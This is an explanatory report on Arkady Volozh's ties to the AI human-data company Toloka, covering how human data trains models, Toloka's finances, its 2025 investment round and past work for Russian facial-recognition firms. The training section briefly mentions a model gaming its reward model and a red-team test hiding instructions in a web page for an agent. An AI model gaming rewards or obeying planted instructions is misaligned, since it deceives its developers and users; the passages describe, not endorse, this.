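# Arkady Volozh on Toloka and Human Data for AI

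## What is Toloka, and how is Volozh connected with it?

Toloka is a company that supplies AI developers with human data, which includes examples, ratings, corrections and test questions that people create for training or testing models. It began in 2014 as a project inside Yandex, the Russian search company, and its founder, Olga Megorskaya, still runs it. Arkady Volozh co-founded Yandex and now heads Nebius, the Amsterdam cloud company that kept Toloka when Yandex broke up. In 2025, Nebius gave up majority voting control of Toloka in an investment led by Jeff Bezos's firm, but kept a large economic stake. Nebius (2025) announced that Volozh would join Toloka's board as a non-executive director.

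Volozh was born in 1964 in Soviet Kazakhstan, studied applied mathematics in Moscow, and started Yandex with an old schoolmate, Ilya Segalovich (Benson, 2025, *Arkady Volozh's Second Act*). In June 2022 the European Union imposed sanctions on him, accusing him of heading a company that promoted Russian state media and narratives, and he resigned at once. He publicly condemned the invasion of Ukraine in August 2023, and the EU took him off its list in March 2024. That July, a Russian consortium completed its $5.4 billion purchase of Yandex's Russian assets (Reuters, 2024, *Split from Russia's Yandex, Nebius plans $1 billion AI infrastructure investment*). The Dutch parent company renamed itself Nebius Group, with Volozh as chief executive. Its core business from the start was an AI cloud, and The Bell lists three others that came with it: Toloka, the training school TripleTen, and Avride,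 which develops self-driving cars and delivery robots.

Toloka's original business was data labeling, which means attaching answers or categories to raw material. Megorskaya told Chowdhry, in *Toloka*, that the company was founded because machine learning needed labeled examples faster than anyone could produce them in-house. Her solution was a crowdsourcing platform that split large jobs into very small tasks, such as marking the objects in a picture or sorting search queries into categories, and sent them to people around the world, who didn't need a degree to do them. Platforms of this kind usually catch mistakes by giving the same item to several people and comparing their answers, or by including items with known answers. By mid-2024 Toloka advertised more than 200,000 workers active each month, whom it called Tolokers, and more than 800 active projects a day.

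### How human data gets into a model

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. It can then continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Most of the data Toloka now sells is used after this stage.

The simplest kind is a written demonstration. A person writes a request and a good answer to it, and the developer trains the model to give that answer to that request. Toloka sells these pairs in many fields and languages under the name "instruction tuning."

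Demonstrations are slow to write, and it is often easier to recognise a good answer than to compose one. That is the reason for preference data. A person reads two answers to the same request and records which is better. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to give every answer a score. In the usual method, if answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

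$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of three points means about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. The developer can then have the main model write new answers and reinforce those that score well, so a limited number of human judgments can guide much more training. But the reward model only approximates people's judgments, and the main model can learn to write answers that score well without being good.

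For longer work, such as a legal memo, a judgment that one answer is better than another gives little information. An expert may instead write a grading guide that lists what a good answer has to contain and assigns points to each item. A person or another model can then use the guide to grade thousands of answers. Some work doesn't need a judge because a program can check the result. Developers call the resulting training signal a verifiable reward. People may still write the problem and the check.

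Toloka builds simulated workplaces where agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by operating software, can practise. The industry calls these RL gyms, after reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. A gym might hold a copy of a shop's customer database, an inbox, a refund policy and a task, such as dealing with a complaint. The agent tries the task many times, a final check tests whether the right refund went to the right customer, and training reinforces the attempts that passed. Toloka's *Training data* page lists replicas of the software connections that agents use, testbeds for operating a computer, and recordings of whole tasks done step by step, which agents learn from as chatbots learn from written demonstrations.

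Evaluation uses much the same material to measure a model without changing it. Experts may compare two models' answers side by side or mark one answer at a time, often to check whether a new version is worse at something the old one did well. Red teaming is a form of evaluation in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. For example, a tester might hide an instruction in a web page that an agent is about to read, and see whether the agent follows it. The company's research group, Toloka Research, says it also tests for social bias and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

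### One problem from author to model

In an invented example, a mathematician working for Toloka writes a problem for university students: count the two-by-two matrices with entries 0, 1 or 2 that give the identity matrix when squared, with all arithmetic done modulo 3. The mathematician gives 13 as the answer and includes a worked solution.

A second mathematician solves the problem without seeing the answer and gets 14. Both did the algebra correctly, but the reviewer counted the identity matrix. The wording didn't exclude it, though the author had meant to. The author adds "other than the identity", both agree on 13, and the problem passes. Without the reviewer, a model could have lost marks for reading a badly worded question correctly.

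Toloka also advertises more than 50 automated quality-control methods and 61 anti-fraud methods, and Megorskaya told Chowdhry that the company uses a mix of language models and people to check the work.

Next, somebody gives the problem to a current model ten times. The problem is useful if the model solves it only some of the time, because a model that always succeeds has little left to learn from it, and if the model never succeeds, trial and error has nothing to reinforce. For example, the model might correctly answer 13 three times and answer 12 the other seven because it overlooks the matrix with 2s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

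The developer can now use the problem in several ways. The worked solution can serve as a demonstration. A program can compare the model's final number with 13 and reward a match. This is a verifiable reward, though two people had to establish that 13 was right. Since a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, the author might add a grading guide: one point for finding the twelve matrices whose diagonal entries add up to 0 modulo 3, one for finding the matrix that the model tends to miss, and one for showing that there are no others. A mathematician could also produce preference data by ranking two of the model's attempts.

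The problem can also go into a test, but then it has to stay out of the training data, since a model that has already seen the answer may simply repeat it. Toloka Arena, Toloka's set of tests for agents, is private for this reason. It had been used to evaluate over 40 models by August 2026, according to Nebius' *Letter to shareholders Q2 2026* (2026). AI labs can also license the datasets to train and test their own models, but a task a lab has trained on no longer works as a fair test.

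### From small tasks to expert work

Writing and checking such a problem takes people with a mathematical education, and Toloka had not recruited its old crowd for that. The company changed its business in 2023. In a July 2024 investor overview, Nebius (2024) described a move from a mass audience to highly skilled contractors, who use language models to help them produce data for generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. Toloka planned to shut its old crowdsourcing platform by the end of 2024 and was building a new one from scratch. In April 2024 it had launched Mindrift, a platform for contracting experts and communicating with them. By July, Mindrift had more than 5,000 experts, and Toloka said it could add about 1,500 a month. Toloka itself had about 200 employees.

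Nebius (2024) reported that Toloka's revenue in the second quarter of 2024 was five times that of the previous quarter and twice that of a year earlier, with generative AI making up about 80% of it. If both multiples refer to total revenue, as they appear to, revenue in the first quarter of 2024 was only about two-fifths of what it had been in the second quarter of 2023, most likely because the old business shrank before the new one arrived. The rebound came as Toloka moved a large project for an unnamed "Big Tech" customer from a pilot into production.

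In the third quarter, the share of generative AI passed 85%, and revenue from it was more than four times what it had been a year earlier, according to Nebius (2024). Toloka was by then the group's second-largest source of revenue, though much smaller than the cloud business, which accounted for about two-thirds of the $43.3 million the group took in that quarter. That left roughly $14 million for Toloka, TripleTen and Avride together.

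Nebius (2025) reported that Toloka's revenue more than doubled year on year in the first quarter of 2025 and that all its major contracts with frontier labs, the developers of the most advanced models, had been renewed. However, revenue in the first quarter of 2024 was weak, and twice that amount would still be less than half of what Toloka earned in the second quarter of 2024. Revenue may have grown by much more than that, but the percentage alone does not show that Toloka was still growing from one quarter to the next.

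Nebius and Toloka both say Toloka's customers include Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Shopify, the image-generation company Recraft, and Poolside, which develops AI for writing software. Confidentiality agreements cover most of the work, but Megorskaya described two cases to Chowdhry. Poolside used the platform to reach vetted developers, who wrote difficult programming problems and solutions for training. Shopify had millions of messy product listings to sort into 10,000 categories. A model did most of the sorting and people settled the doubtful cases. By Megorskaya's account, the result was 95% accurate within days. The Shopify work is closer to the old labeling business than to expert data like Poolside's, though a model now does most of what the crowd once did.

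In May 2025 Megorskaya wrote in *Toloka fuels next stage of growth with investment led by Bezos Expeditions* that Toloka had over 200,000 "experts and annotators" in more than 100 countries, covering over 50 fields of knowledge and 40 languages. Most of these people are probably annotators from the general crowd, because Toloka had claimed about as many monthly workers in its crowdsourcing days, with the same numbers of countries and languages. If Mindrift had kept adding 1,500 experts a month from July 2024, it would have had about 20,000 by May 2025, a tenth of the total. That is a rough guess based on a rate Toloka said it could reach, but it is probably closer to the number of people producing expert data than 200,000 is.

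Fewer figures are available for 2026, and the August letter from Nebius gives neither revenue nor headcount for Toloka. In March, Toloka was advertising experts in more than 90 domains on a self-service platform, where customers set up their own data projects. The August letter shows that the company was expanding in several areas: ready-made datasets in coding, science and reasoning; RL gyms; synthetic data (produced by a model instead of a person); and data for robots, including recordings of people operating machines remotely. Megorskaya told Chowdhry that robotics has revived demand for the large general crowd, because robots need data on a great variety of ordinary scenes and movements.

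For language models and agents, Toloka now plays down selling experts' time. Its *Platform for AI engineers* page describes a market that has moved from reselling expert hours to training environments that are "built, not staffed". Accordingly, customers of the managed service pay to set up the team, then for computing power and for each task according to its complexity. They also pay a capped share that depends on how much the model improves on a test agreed beforehand. Customers still pay for experts, with a monthly retainer for those who do continuing annotation.

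## What has Volozh himself said about Toloka and human data?

Volozh has said little about Toloka, and what he has said mostly concerns its value as a business. He has praised its leadership and investors, and he has named it among the holdings that could raise money for Nebius's cloud. In his known remarks, he does not argue that AI needs human data or that experts should produce it. Those arguments come from Megorskaya, unsigned passages in Nebius's publications, and Mikhail Parakhin, the Shopify executive who invested in Toloka alongside Bezos's firm.

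### Bottlenecks, July 2024 to January 2025

When Nebius Group launched in July 2024, Volozh said in a statement on the company's behalf that the whole industry had to overcome an "AI infrastructure deficit", and he compared the task to building railways in the industrial revolution. He also said his company had the expertise to address "some of the fundamental bottlenecks in AI", which he called "technology for technologists", or T2T. Marrow (2024), in *Russian tech firm Yandex's ex-international businesses launch as Nebius Group*, reported two of these phrases from an interview with him.

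Volozh didn't connect his description to Toloka, though it would have fitted quite well. Toloka's customers are technologists, and he spoke of bottlenecks in the plural. AI developers need data as well as chips, electricity and skilled staff. More chips do little good without something useful to train on, so a shortage of good training problems can also hold up a model. Toloka appears only in an unsigned list further down the announcement, as a "data partner" for every stage from training to evaluation.

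He was more specific in an interview with The Bell that week, saying that infrastructure was the industry's biggest bottleneck and that everybody was short of data centers and electricity. The Bell thought his plan for the cloud business was the clearest, and described Toloka in its own words as "a neural network training service".

At the launch, Volozh said that Europe's challenge in AI was competing for talent, and he counted the group's engineers among its greatest assets. Those engineers build data centers and software, so his praise of them has no bearing on whether a model needs experts such as physicists to write its practice problems.

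The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* with Volozh, from January 2025, calls Toloka "a data partner for GenAI", but the words may not be his. They appear in an answer to a question about the group's businesses, and The Innovator put Volozh's initials before his other answers but not this one. The answer probably came from Nebius, since it also mentions ClickHouse, a database company, as one "which we founded", but either Volozh or his staff could have written it. In either case, the phrase describes Toloka without giving an opinion of it.

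In the answers marked with his initials, Volozh estimated that about half of the world's AI chips went to the biggest model developers for their own use, 10% to 20% reached the market through a few giant cloud companies, and smaller providers such as Nebius had the rest. He predicted that 2025 would bring new leaders in AI infrastructure and would be the year of autonomous cars. He had agreed to discuss only those two subjects, so it means little that he didn't mention Toloka.

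In the interview, Volozh described a need for driverless cars and gave a reason to think the technology can meet it. He said that people want more taxi rides than human drivers can provide, and that Waymo and several Chinese companies had shown that driverless cars work. He could have made a similar case for Toloka by explaining what models still get wrong and why people are the ones to correct it, but his statements about the company don't do this.

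### The statement of 7 May 2025

Volozh's fullest comment on Toloka is a five-sentence quotation in Nebius's press release announcing the investment led by Bezos Expeditions, Jeff Bezos's investment firm. Companies often draft such quotations for their executives, so the wording may not be his, but he put his name to it.

Volozh called the arrival of Bezos and Parakhin "a strong endorsement of the quality of Toloka's business and leadership". He said he and his colleagues had enthusiastically backed Megorskaya and her team "since day one", and that the deal was the best way for Toloka to grow faster and take advantage of the AI revolution. He added that Nebius remained committed to Toloka's long-term success.

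The endorsement shows that two well-informed investors had looked at Toloka and expected it to do well. But they could have been betting on its managers, its software or its list of customers. Even a correct bet on the demand for expert data would only show that AI companies were going to buy it. It wouldn't show that they'd get better models than they could have got by other means, and Volozh offered no opinion on that.

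The phrase "since day one" also has some basis, because Toloka began inside Yandex and Volozh's group kept it through the breakup. He did not say why it was worth keeping.

The rest of his statement is about Nebius. He presented the deal as another sign that Nebius was a place where "exceptional companies can be born and scaled", and gave ClickHouse and Avride, the self-driving company, as other examples. The group had incubated ClickHouse and then developed it with money from venture capital firms. ClickHouse makes software for storing and searching large amounts of data, which has nothing to do with human judgment. It resembles Toloka in that the group built up both companies, brought in outside investors and kept a share of each. The comparison makes more sense as a way to tell shareholders how Nebius creates valuable companies than as an explanation of why human data matters.

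### Who made the claims about safety?

In an unattributed part of the same press release, Nebius made a much larger claim for Toloka, saying that its work "plays a vital role" in ensuring that advanced AI systems are safe, "aligned with human values" and ready for responsible deployment. Nebius also credited Toloka with deep expertise in red teaming and in testing the safety of agents. Megorskaya, who is quoted in the release, also used the phrase about human values. Volozh's quotation does not contain the words "data", "human" or "safe".

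It would be a mistake to quote the passage as Volozh's own view, although as chief executive he is responsible for what Nebius publishes and presumably had no objection to it. Nebius wrote the passage for an announcement to investors, describing a business it partly owns, and gave no supporting evidence.

Some of the claim is plausible. Red teaming can expose faults for the developer to repair, though testers can't try every attack, and preference data can steer a model away from answers that people dislike. But those people were hired by Toloka and judge by the customer's guidelines, so their choices are much narrower than "human values". It is reasonable to say that such work helps make AI safer, but "ensuring" its safety is more than any data supplier can do.

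The letter to shareholders that Nebius published on 20 May 2025 uses the word "alignment" in a more modest sense. Its unsigned section on Toloka lists alignment as one of the stages of AI development for which the company provides data, along with training, fine-tuning and evaluation. Here it means the part of training that gets a model to behave as its developer intends, and a company can sell data for that stage without promising anything about how the model will turn out.

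In August 2026 Nebius went further in one respect, calling the data that Toloka provides "essential" for developing language models and AI agents. This comes close to saying that AI needs human data, but Toloka was also selling synthetic data by then, and Nebius didn't distinguish between the two. This statement, too, comes from an unsigned section of the letter. Volozh's own part, about a page long, does not mention Toloka.

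### Toloka as a source of money

Volozh signed the opening of the May 2025 letter, which lists Toloka as one of three holdings that could help fund Nebius's growth. He wrote that Nebius planned to raise part of the money by "tapping into our non-core businesses and equity stakes", and that he knew of no other company in its sector that could raise potentially billions of dollars this way. He said ClickHouse could bring in a lot of capital if something like a sale or stock market listing let Nebius turn its shares into cash. Avride was looking for strategic investors and partners. Toloka had "the potential for strong future growth", and Nebius still held most of the economic stake in it.

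For the second time in two weeks, Volozh explained Toloka's promise by pointing to its investors, citing the recent funding round and their calibre. He didn't say that its growth would come from a rising need for human data, or announce a plan to sell any of Toloka.

Nebius had good reason to think about money. According to the transcript of that day's earnings call in MarketBeat's *Nebius Group Q1 2025 Earnings Report* (2025), it planned to spend about $2 billion on data centers and equipment in 2025. By the end of March it had spent $544 million and had $1.44 billion in cash. The remaining $1.46 billion or so would have used up all its cash, before counting income or running costs. An executive in that position, writing to shareholders, would naturally describe a stake in a growing company as something that could help fund the business.

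Volozh spoke three times on the call and did not mention Toloka. He opened with the strong demand for computing, later described the customers he hoped to win, and near the end answered a question about Avride. His colleague Tom Blackwell, who presented the company's finances, said the new investors would help Toloka become one of the top AI data companies, and that Nebius's shareholders would benefit because of Nebius's majority economic stake. Another colleague, Neil Doshi, the head of investor relations, took a question about Toloka's deconsolidation (the removal of its results from Nebius's accounts) and said the investment validated Toloka's prospects.

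Doshi was reading out the questions and deciding who should answer them, so Volozh's silence partly reflects how the call was organised. But Toloka would have been an obvious thing to bring up when he named four groups of customers from which growth could come: young AI companies, frontier labs, ordinary businesses and national AI projects. Of the frontier labs he said, "We haven't tapped this market yet." Toloka was already selling to that market, with Anthropic among its customers, so Volozh was evidently thinking only of the cloud. He did not suggest that Toloka's relationships with the labs might help the cloud win their business, or that he had learned anything about the labs' needs from their spending on data.

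On the next earnings call, on 7 August 2025, Volozh made his only known spoken remark about Toloka from this period. He said Nebius had raised over $4 billion and had access to "potentially billions of dollars more" through its non-core businesses and stakes, "such as Avride, ClickHouse, Toloka". The transcript in Fintool's *Nebius Group* (2025) identifies speakers only by number, and gives Volozh and Blackwell the same one. AllMind's *NBIS Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) shows that the speaker was Volozh, because the next speaker, named as finance chief Dado Alonso, begins by thanking "Arkady".

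Toloka was probably the smallest part of those billions. Blackwell had said that ClickHouse was reportedly raising money in May at a valuation of around $6 billion. Nebius owned about 28% of it, a stake that would be worth about $1.7 billion. On the August call, Alonso recalled that Nebius had forecast 2025 revenue of $50 million to $70 million for Toloka and $400 million to $600 million for the core business. A chief executive with a few minutes to speak to investors could leave out a business of that size without thinking poorly of it.

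### From the end of 2025

Volozh has continued to talk about what is scarce, but he has not included data. In a written statement on the day of the August call, published by Nebius (2025), he defined AI infrastructure as "compute, software and services" and said that demand for it would only get stronger. Oninvest's *Nebius closed a $3 billion deal with Meta* (2025) quotes him telling shareholders in November that the only real constraint on Nebius's revenue growth that year was how much capacity it could bring online. In August 2026 he wrote in the letter from Nebius that the industry had two constraints, capital and capacity.

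Volozh gave his longest list of the main bottlenecks in AI in a 2026 interview with Business Insider, naming "four Cs": capacity, capital, chips and customers. Briefly's *Nebius CEO Arkady Volozh explains why his blockbuster Meta deal isn't the endgame* summarises the interview.

Volozh's lists show what he is focused on, but they are weak evidence about what he thinks a model developer needs, and they don't show that he considers data plentiful or human data unimportant. The November remark was explicitly about Nebius's own revenue. Among the four Cs, a shortage of customers can hold back a company that rents out computers, but it doesn't stop a lab from training a better model. Volozh was describing the obstacles to building and selling computing capacity, and a cloud provider doesn't normally supply its customers' training data.

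Meanwhile, Nebius found other ways to pay for its growth. New Project Media's *Nebius to pursue full-stack AI cloud expansion leveraging hyperscale data center contracts* (2026) reports that Volozh told a Morgan Stanley conference that contracts with the largest technology companies provided cash flow for expanding the cloud. Some customers were paying in full in advance. By August 2026 Nebius had $8 billion in cash and expected more than $9 billion in customer prepayments over the year. Volozh no longer needed to point to Toloka when shareholders asked about funding, which may be why his part of that letter doesn't mention it.

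### Did he believe in human data, or in Toloka as an asset?

The case that Volozh believes AI will keep needing human data rests mainly on what he did. His group supported Toloka for years, kept it through the breakup of Yandex, and held on to most of the economic stake when it gave up control. He also agreed to join the board. If he had expected models to stop needing people soon, he would have had a good opportunity to sell out in May 2025, when Bezos's firm invested.

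But the group also kept a training school, a self-driving company and a share in a database company, so keeping Toloka doesn't necessarily reflect a particular view of human data. A bet on Toloka is also not purely a bet on human experts, because the company sells synthetic data and simulated workplaces too, and could prosper even if its customers came to need fewer experts. Nebius's main business doesn't obviously benefit more from data made by people than from data made by machines. In its August 2026 letter, Nebius listed generating synthetic data among the growing uses of its cloud.

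Volozh said twice that he valued Toloka as an asset, in the signed letter of May 2025 and on the August call, so this conclusion needs much less inference. The main reason for caution is that he was addressing shareholders, who want to know how a company will finance its plans. He would have told them much the same whether or not he had strong views on training data. He may also hold both opinions, since Toloka is a valuable asset only if AI developers keep buying what it sells.

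A longer conversation outside the earnings season would be a better guide to Volozh's views. The most likely candidate is *Nebius's Arkady Volozh on What it Takes to Build Infrastructure*, a podcast he recorded with the venture capital firm Accel when Nebius was less than a year old. Its chapter list includes about seven minutes on the group's "product portfolio strategy". Just before that, Volozh explains why he starts with the team rather than the product, which would fit his May 2025 statement praising Megorskaya and her colleagues without mentioning what they make.

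## What did the investment led by Bezos Expeditions change?

The investment gave Toloka a new chairman and a new board, and it ended Nebius's control of the company but left Nebius with most of Toloka's value. Toloka put the total invested at $72 million, according to Reuters' *Amazon's Bezos leads new investment in AI data company Toloka*. Bezos Expeditions led the round, and Mikhail Parakhin, Shopify's chief technology officer, also took part. The deal took effect on 2 May 2025, five days before Nebius announced it.

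Parakhin became executive chairman, a title that usually means helping to run the company as well as chairing its board. Megorskaya stayed on as chief executive and joined the board. Volozh and Charles Ryan, an independent director of Nebius, became non-executive directors, who vote on major decisions but don't manage the business. Of the four directors Nebius named, two came from Nebius and none from Bezos Expeditions.

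### Where the money went

The outside investors bought new shares from Toloka, so their money went to the company and not to Nebius. Nebius's *Form 6-K* (2025), a September filing with the US securities regulator, shows that Nebius also put in $39 million of its own cash. Later in May, Volozh told shareholders that stakes such as Toloka could help pay for the cloud business, but in this deal Nebius paid out cash instead of raising it. Spending that money is better evidence of Nebius's confidence in Toloka than the praise in the press release.

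The filing does not make clear whether the $72 million includes Nebius's $39 million. If it does, Nebius supplied more than half of a round that Bezos's firm led, and outside investors supplied about $33 million. If it doesn't, Toloka raised $111 million in all.

Either sum was large for a business of Toloka's size. The same filing gives Toloka's results separately, up to the day Nebius lost control:

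| $ million | January to June 2024 | January to 2 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 12.1 | 6.4 |
| Direct cost of the work sold | 14.3 | 8.4 |
| All operating costs | 34.9 | 19.3 |
| Net loss | 23.0 | 13.2 |

In both periods Toloka spent more on delivering its work than customers paid for it, even before counting engineers, sales staff and offices. In early 2025 its direct costs were about $1.31 for each dollar of revenue.

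Toloka's revenue was no longer growing when it raised the money. Nebius had said that revenue in the second quarter of 2024 was five times that of the first, which would put the second quarter at about $10 million, or $3.4 million a month. In the first four months of 2025, Toloka took in about $1.6 million a month, less than half as much. To reach $50 million, the low end of Nebius's forecast for 2025, Toloka would have needed about $5.5 million a month for the rest of the year.

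Toloka had $14.9 million in cash at the end of 2024 and $3.7 million on the day of the deal. At the rate it was losing money, the $3.7 million would have lasted little more than a month. Toloka was not necessarily about to fail, since Nebius had plenty of cash and could presumably have kept paying its bills. But the investment paid for Toloka's ordinary running costs as well as the faster growth that both companies advertised. Megorskaya told Reuters that she expected growth especially in the United States, and that the money would support products in which human experts work with AI agents.

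### Most of the value, less than half of the votes

A company can issue shares with different numbers of votes. Suppose one owner has 70 shares with one vote each, and the other owners have 30 shares with three votes each. If every share has the same claim on the company's value, the first owner is entitled to 70% of it. But the others have 90 votes, so the first owner has only about 44% of the votes.

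Toloka reached a similar result by dividing its stock into voting and non-voting shares. If 41 of the first owner's 70 shares in the example had no vote and every other share had one, that owner would have 29 of the 59 votes, or 49%. Nebius kept the same percentage of the votes in Toloka, according to its September filing.

Nebius describes its economic stake in Toloka only as a "significant majority", but its accounts allow a rough estimate. Nebius valued its holding at $130.6 million when the deal closed. Of this, $97.0 million was in preferred shares, which usually entitle their owners to be paid first if the company is sold or closes, and $33.6 million was in common shares. Nebius had about 64% of the total if outside investors held another $72 million, or about 80% if they held only $33 million. This estimate leaves out any shares that employees own and treats the two kinds of share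 alike, so the true figure could be some way off. On these assumptions, the whole of Toloka was worth between roughly $160 million and $200 million.

With 49% of the votes, Nebius can no longer decide a shareholder vote alone, but it can win with the support of a very small shareholder. Nebius states in the filing that it still has "significant influence" over Toloka's operations. Toloka became independent in the sense that its largest owner can't give it orders, though it would be hard to run the company for long against Nebius's wishes.

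### How Toloka left Nebius's accounts

A parent company normally includes all the revenue and costs of a company it controls in its own results, even if it owns only part of that company. Once Nebius lost its majority of the votes, it had to stop doing this for Toloka, which is called deconsolidation. Nebius' results for the second quarter of 2025, published that August in its *Form 6-K* (2025), were the first without Toloka. Nebius also moved Toloka's past results into a separate line for discontinued operations, even though Toloka itself hadn't discontinued anything, so that investors could compare the remaining business with earlier periods.

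Nebius now accounts for its common shares in Toloka using the equity method. It records its share of Toloka's profit or loss in a single line and adjusts the book value of the shares to match. It values its preferred shares at the price investors paid in the deal, unless a later sale shows a different price or the shares lose value.

The change gave Nebius a paper gain of $85.9 million but no cash. Nebius had carried Toloka in its books at the value of Toloka's modest assets, and the deal let it replace that figure with one close to what the new investors had paid. On the August earnings call, Nebius told investors to regard the gain as a one-time event, according to AllMind's transcript.

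Nebius said it gave up control to give Toloka more independence and flexibility, and to let its own managers concentrate on the cloud. Megorskaya also gave the first reason, telling Reuters that the important thing about the round was "the needed flexibility to operate independently". The second is easy to believe, since the cloud was by far the larger business and Toloka, though small, needed attention. Improving Nebius's results by removing Toloka's losses seems an unlikely motive, because it made little difference to them. Toloka's operating loss in early 2025 was only about a twentieth of the group's loss for the half-year.

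### Investors with ties to customers

Bezos founded Amazon, which was already a Toloka customer, and Parakhin worked at Shopify, another customer. Megorskaya said in her announcement that Parakhin also advised the board of Recraft, a third customer. These ties could matter because a data supplier learns much about its customers' plans. An order for thousands of legal problems suggests that a lab is trying to improve its model's legal reasoning, and red-teaming results show where a model is weak. Toloka's customers also included Microsoft, which competes with Amazon in cloud computing and AI.

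Bezos's tie is looser than Parakhin's, because he invested through his personal firm and no longer runs Amazon. Parakhin chaired Toloka while holding a senior job at Shopify, one of its customers. He could in principle see the work of Shopify's competitors, or influence the terms on which Shopify bought data.

The announcements by Nebius and Megorskaya contain no evidence that either investor's company got special treatment or that another customer objected. They also describe no rule that keeps directors away from projects in which they have an interest. Toloka's confidentiality agreements presumably limit who can see a customer's data, but they may not stop a chairman from learning which customers are buying more and what they are buying. A customer worried about this would need to ask Toloka what its directors can see.

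### Why the break with Russia mattered

Before the Yandex split, Nebius would have struggled to attract an investor like Bezos, because sanctions prohibited US investment in Russia, as Reuters reported. The Russian businesses that the group sold in 2024 had accounted for about 95% of its assets and employees, so an American who invested in any part of the group would have been going into business with a mostly Russian company.

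The war had also cut the group off from American money in other ways. Nasdaq stopped trading in its shares in early 2022, which gave holders of $1.25 billion of its convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares) the right to demand full repayment. Trading resumed after the group sold its Russian holdings, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI data provider Toloka raises $72M in funding* (2025).

Western investors returned quickly. In December 2024 Nebius raised $700 million from Nvidia, Accel and Orbis Investments. *Отказавшийся от российского паспорта основатель «Яндекса» собрал $20 млрд инвестиций* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that Nebius had raised almost $20 billion on Western markets by August 2026. The largest part came that month, when Nebius increased an offering from $4.5 billion to $5.75 billion because of strong demand. Investors were mostly interested in AI computing, which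 had little to do with Toloka. But the fundraising supports Reuters' point, since the group could hardly have raised this much from them while it owned Yandex's Russian business.

### Work for Russian facial recognition companies

Before the sale, when Toloka belonged to Yandex, its workers did tasks for NTechLab and Tevian, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How we found our gig work surveillance scoop* (March 2024). Both are Russian companies that make facial recognition software, and both are important suppliers to the Moscow city government's surveillance system.

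The reporter, Niamh McIntyre, found the tasks through online forums and videos where Toloka's workers shared tips on doing them quickly. In one task, workers drew boxes around "human bodies" in a security camera image of a girls' dance class. In another, they photographed themselves next to a printed picture of their own face. In a third, they watched footage of people in the street and recorded what those people were doing. Toloka's platform showed which company had ordered each task, which is how the journalists identified the two customers.

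While they were still investigating, the European Union imposed sanctions on both companies for "serious human rights violations in Russia, including arbitrary arrests and detentions". Russians who had fled the country told the Bureau that police had summoned them after cameras recorded them at protests. A group representing Russian dissidents said the authorities had used video to identify many of the mourners they arrested after the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's funeral.

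The evidence that Toloka supplied these companies is strong, because its platform displayed their names. The evidence linking a particular task to an arrest is weaker, because both companies had other customers and nobody has traced the labels from one of these tasks into the software that Moscow's police used. The Bureau's account also includes no reply from Toloka and gives no dates for the tasks, so it doesn't establish whether Toloka did any of the work after the invasion of Ukraine, or after the EU sanctions, which would be more serious.

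By the time Bezos's firm invested, the customers Toloka advertised were mostly American and European. But the case is still relevant to what Nebius claimed when it announced the deal, that Toloka's work helps make AI safe and "aligned with human values". Drawing boxes around people is ordinary data labeling, and whether it does good or harm depends largely on who buys it. Neither Nebius nor Megorskaya said in the announcement which customers Toloka would refuse.

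### Toloka since the deal

Megorskaya told Reuters in May 2025 that Toloka expected to raise money again, but it does not appear to have announced another round since. If Toloka had continued to lose about $3.3 million a month, $72 million would have lasted until around the beginning of 2027, so it would soon need new money, smaller losses or more help from Nebius. If Nebius's contribution came on top of the $72 million, the money would have lasted about a year longer.

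Toloka's losses seem to have continued. By the end of June 2025, less than two months after the deal, Nebius had lowered the book value of its common shares in Toloka from $33.6 million to $25.9 million, mainly to reflect its share of Toloka's losses. Since then, Nebius has published only a combined figure for all its equity-method investments, which was $11.1 million at the end of 2025 and $6.4 million at the end of March 2026 (Nebius, 2026). In June 2025, the only other investment in that group was a venture capital fund, also valued at $6.4 million. If the fund was still in the group at the same value in March 2026, the book value of the common shares in Toloka had fallen to zero.

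That would mean Toloka was still unprofitable nearly a year after the investment, but not that it was worthless. The equity method subtracts losses regardless of what a buyer would pay for the company, and the preferred shares, which made up most of Nebius's holding, are in a different part of the accounts.

Nebius still held its stake in August 2026, when it again listed Toloka as an equity-method investment in the second-quarter results covered by StorageNewsletter's *Nebius*. By then the stake was a very small part of the group. Nebius took in $582.3 million that quarter, more than four times the value it had put on its whole Toloka holding at the time of the deal.

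Volozh probably still sits on Toloka's board, since neither company appears to have announced that he has left. He has one vote as a director and, as chief executive of Nebius, a say in how Nebius uses its 49% of the shareholders' votes.

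## Does the evidence show that expert human data is essential?

The evidence shows that human data improves models, but not that AI development will always need it. Developers have already replaced some of it with automatic checks and with judgments made by other models. Human data has been hardest to replace for tasks such as writing, where no program can reliably distinguish good answers from bad ones.

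### What Megorskaya and Parakhin claim

Megorskaya wrote in her announcement of the Bezos investment that "human input is essential in AI development" and that this had stayed true as Toloka's business changed. She told Reuters that there would "always be the need for control, verification, and help from human experts". Parakhin said demand for expertise in AI data was more urgent than ever.

Megorskaya told Chowdhry that when large language models arrived, people in the industry feared human data would become obsolete, but they soon realised how much they depended on it. Models made simple labeling cheap, so Toloka moved to complex reasoning, where experts still had something to add. By her account, human input becomes more specialised as AI improves rather than disappearing.

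Megorskaya runs a company that sells human data, and Parakhin had just invested in it. They see what AI labs order, so they are well placed to judge demand, but they also gain if customers believe them. Megorskaya admitted to Chowdhry that advances in technology had "threatened our existence", which suggests that demand for a particular kind of human data can collapse quickly.

"Essential" could mean that human data is useful, that a shortage of it holds back progress, or that nothing can replace it. Megorskaya's "always" requires the third meaning, which is much harder to show. Parakhin's remark suggests a shortage, but urgent demand is weak evidence that a lack of data limits progress. A lab that spends billions on chips may eagerly buy data that helps only a little, because it is comparatively cheap. Volozh has named infrastructure as the industry's biggest bottleneck.

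### InstructGPT: a little human data made a large difference

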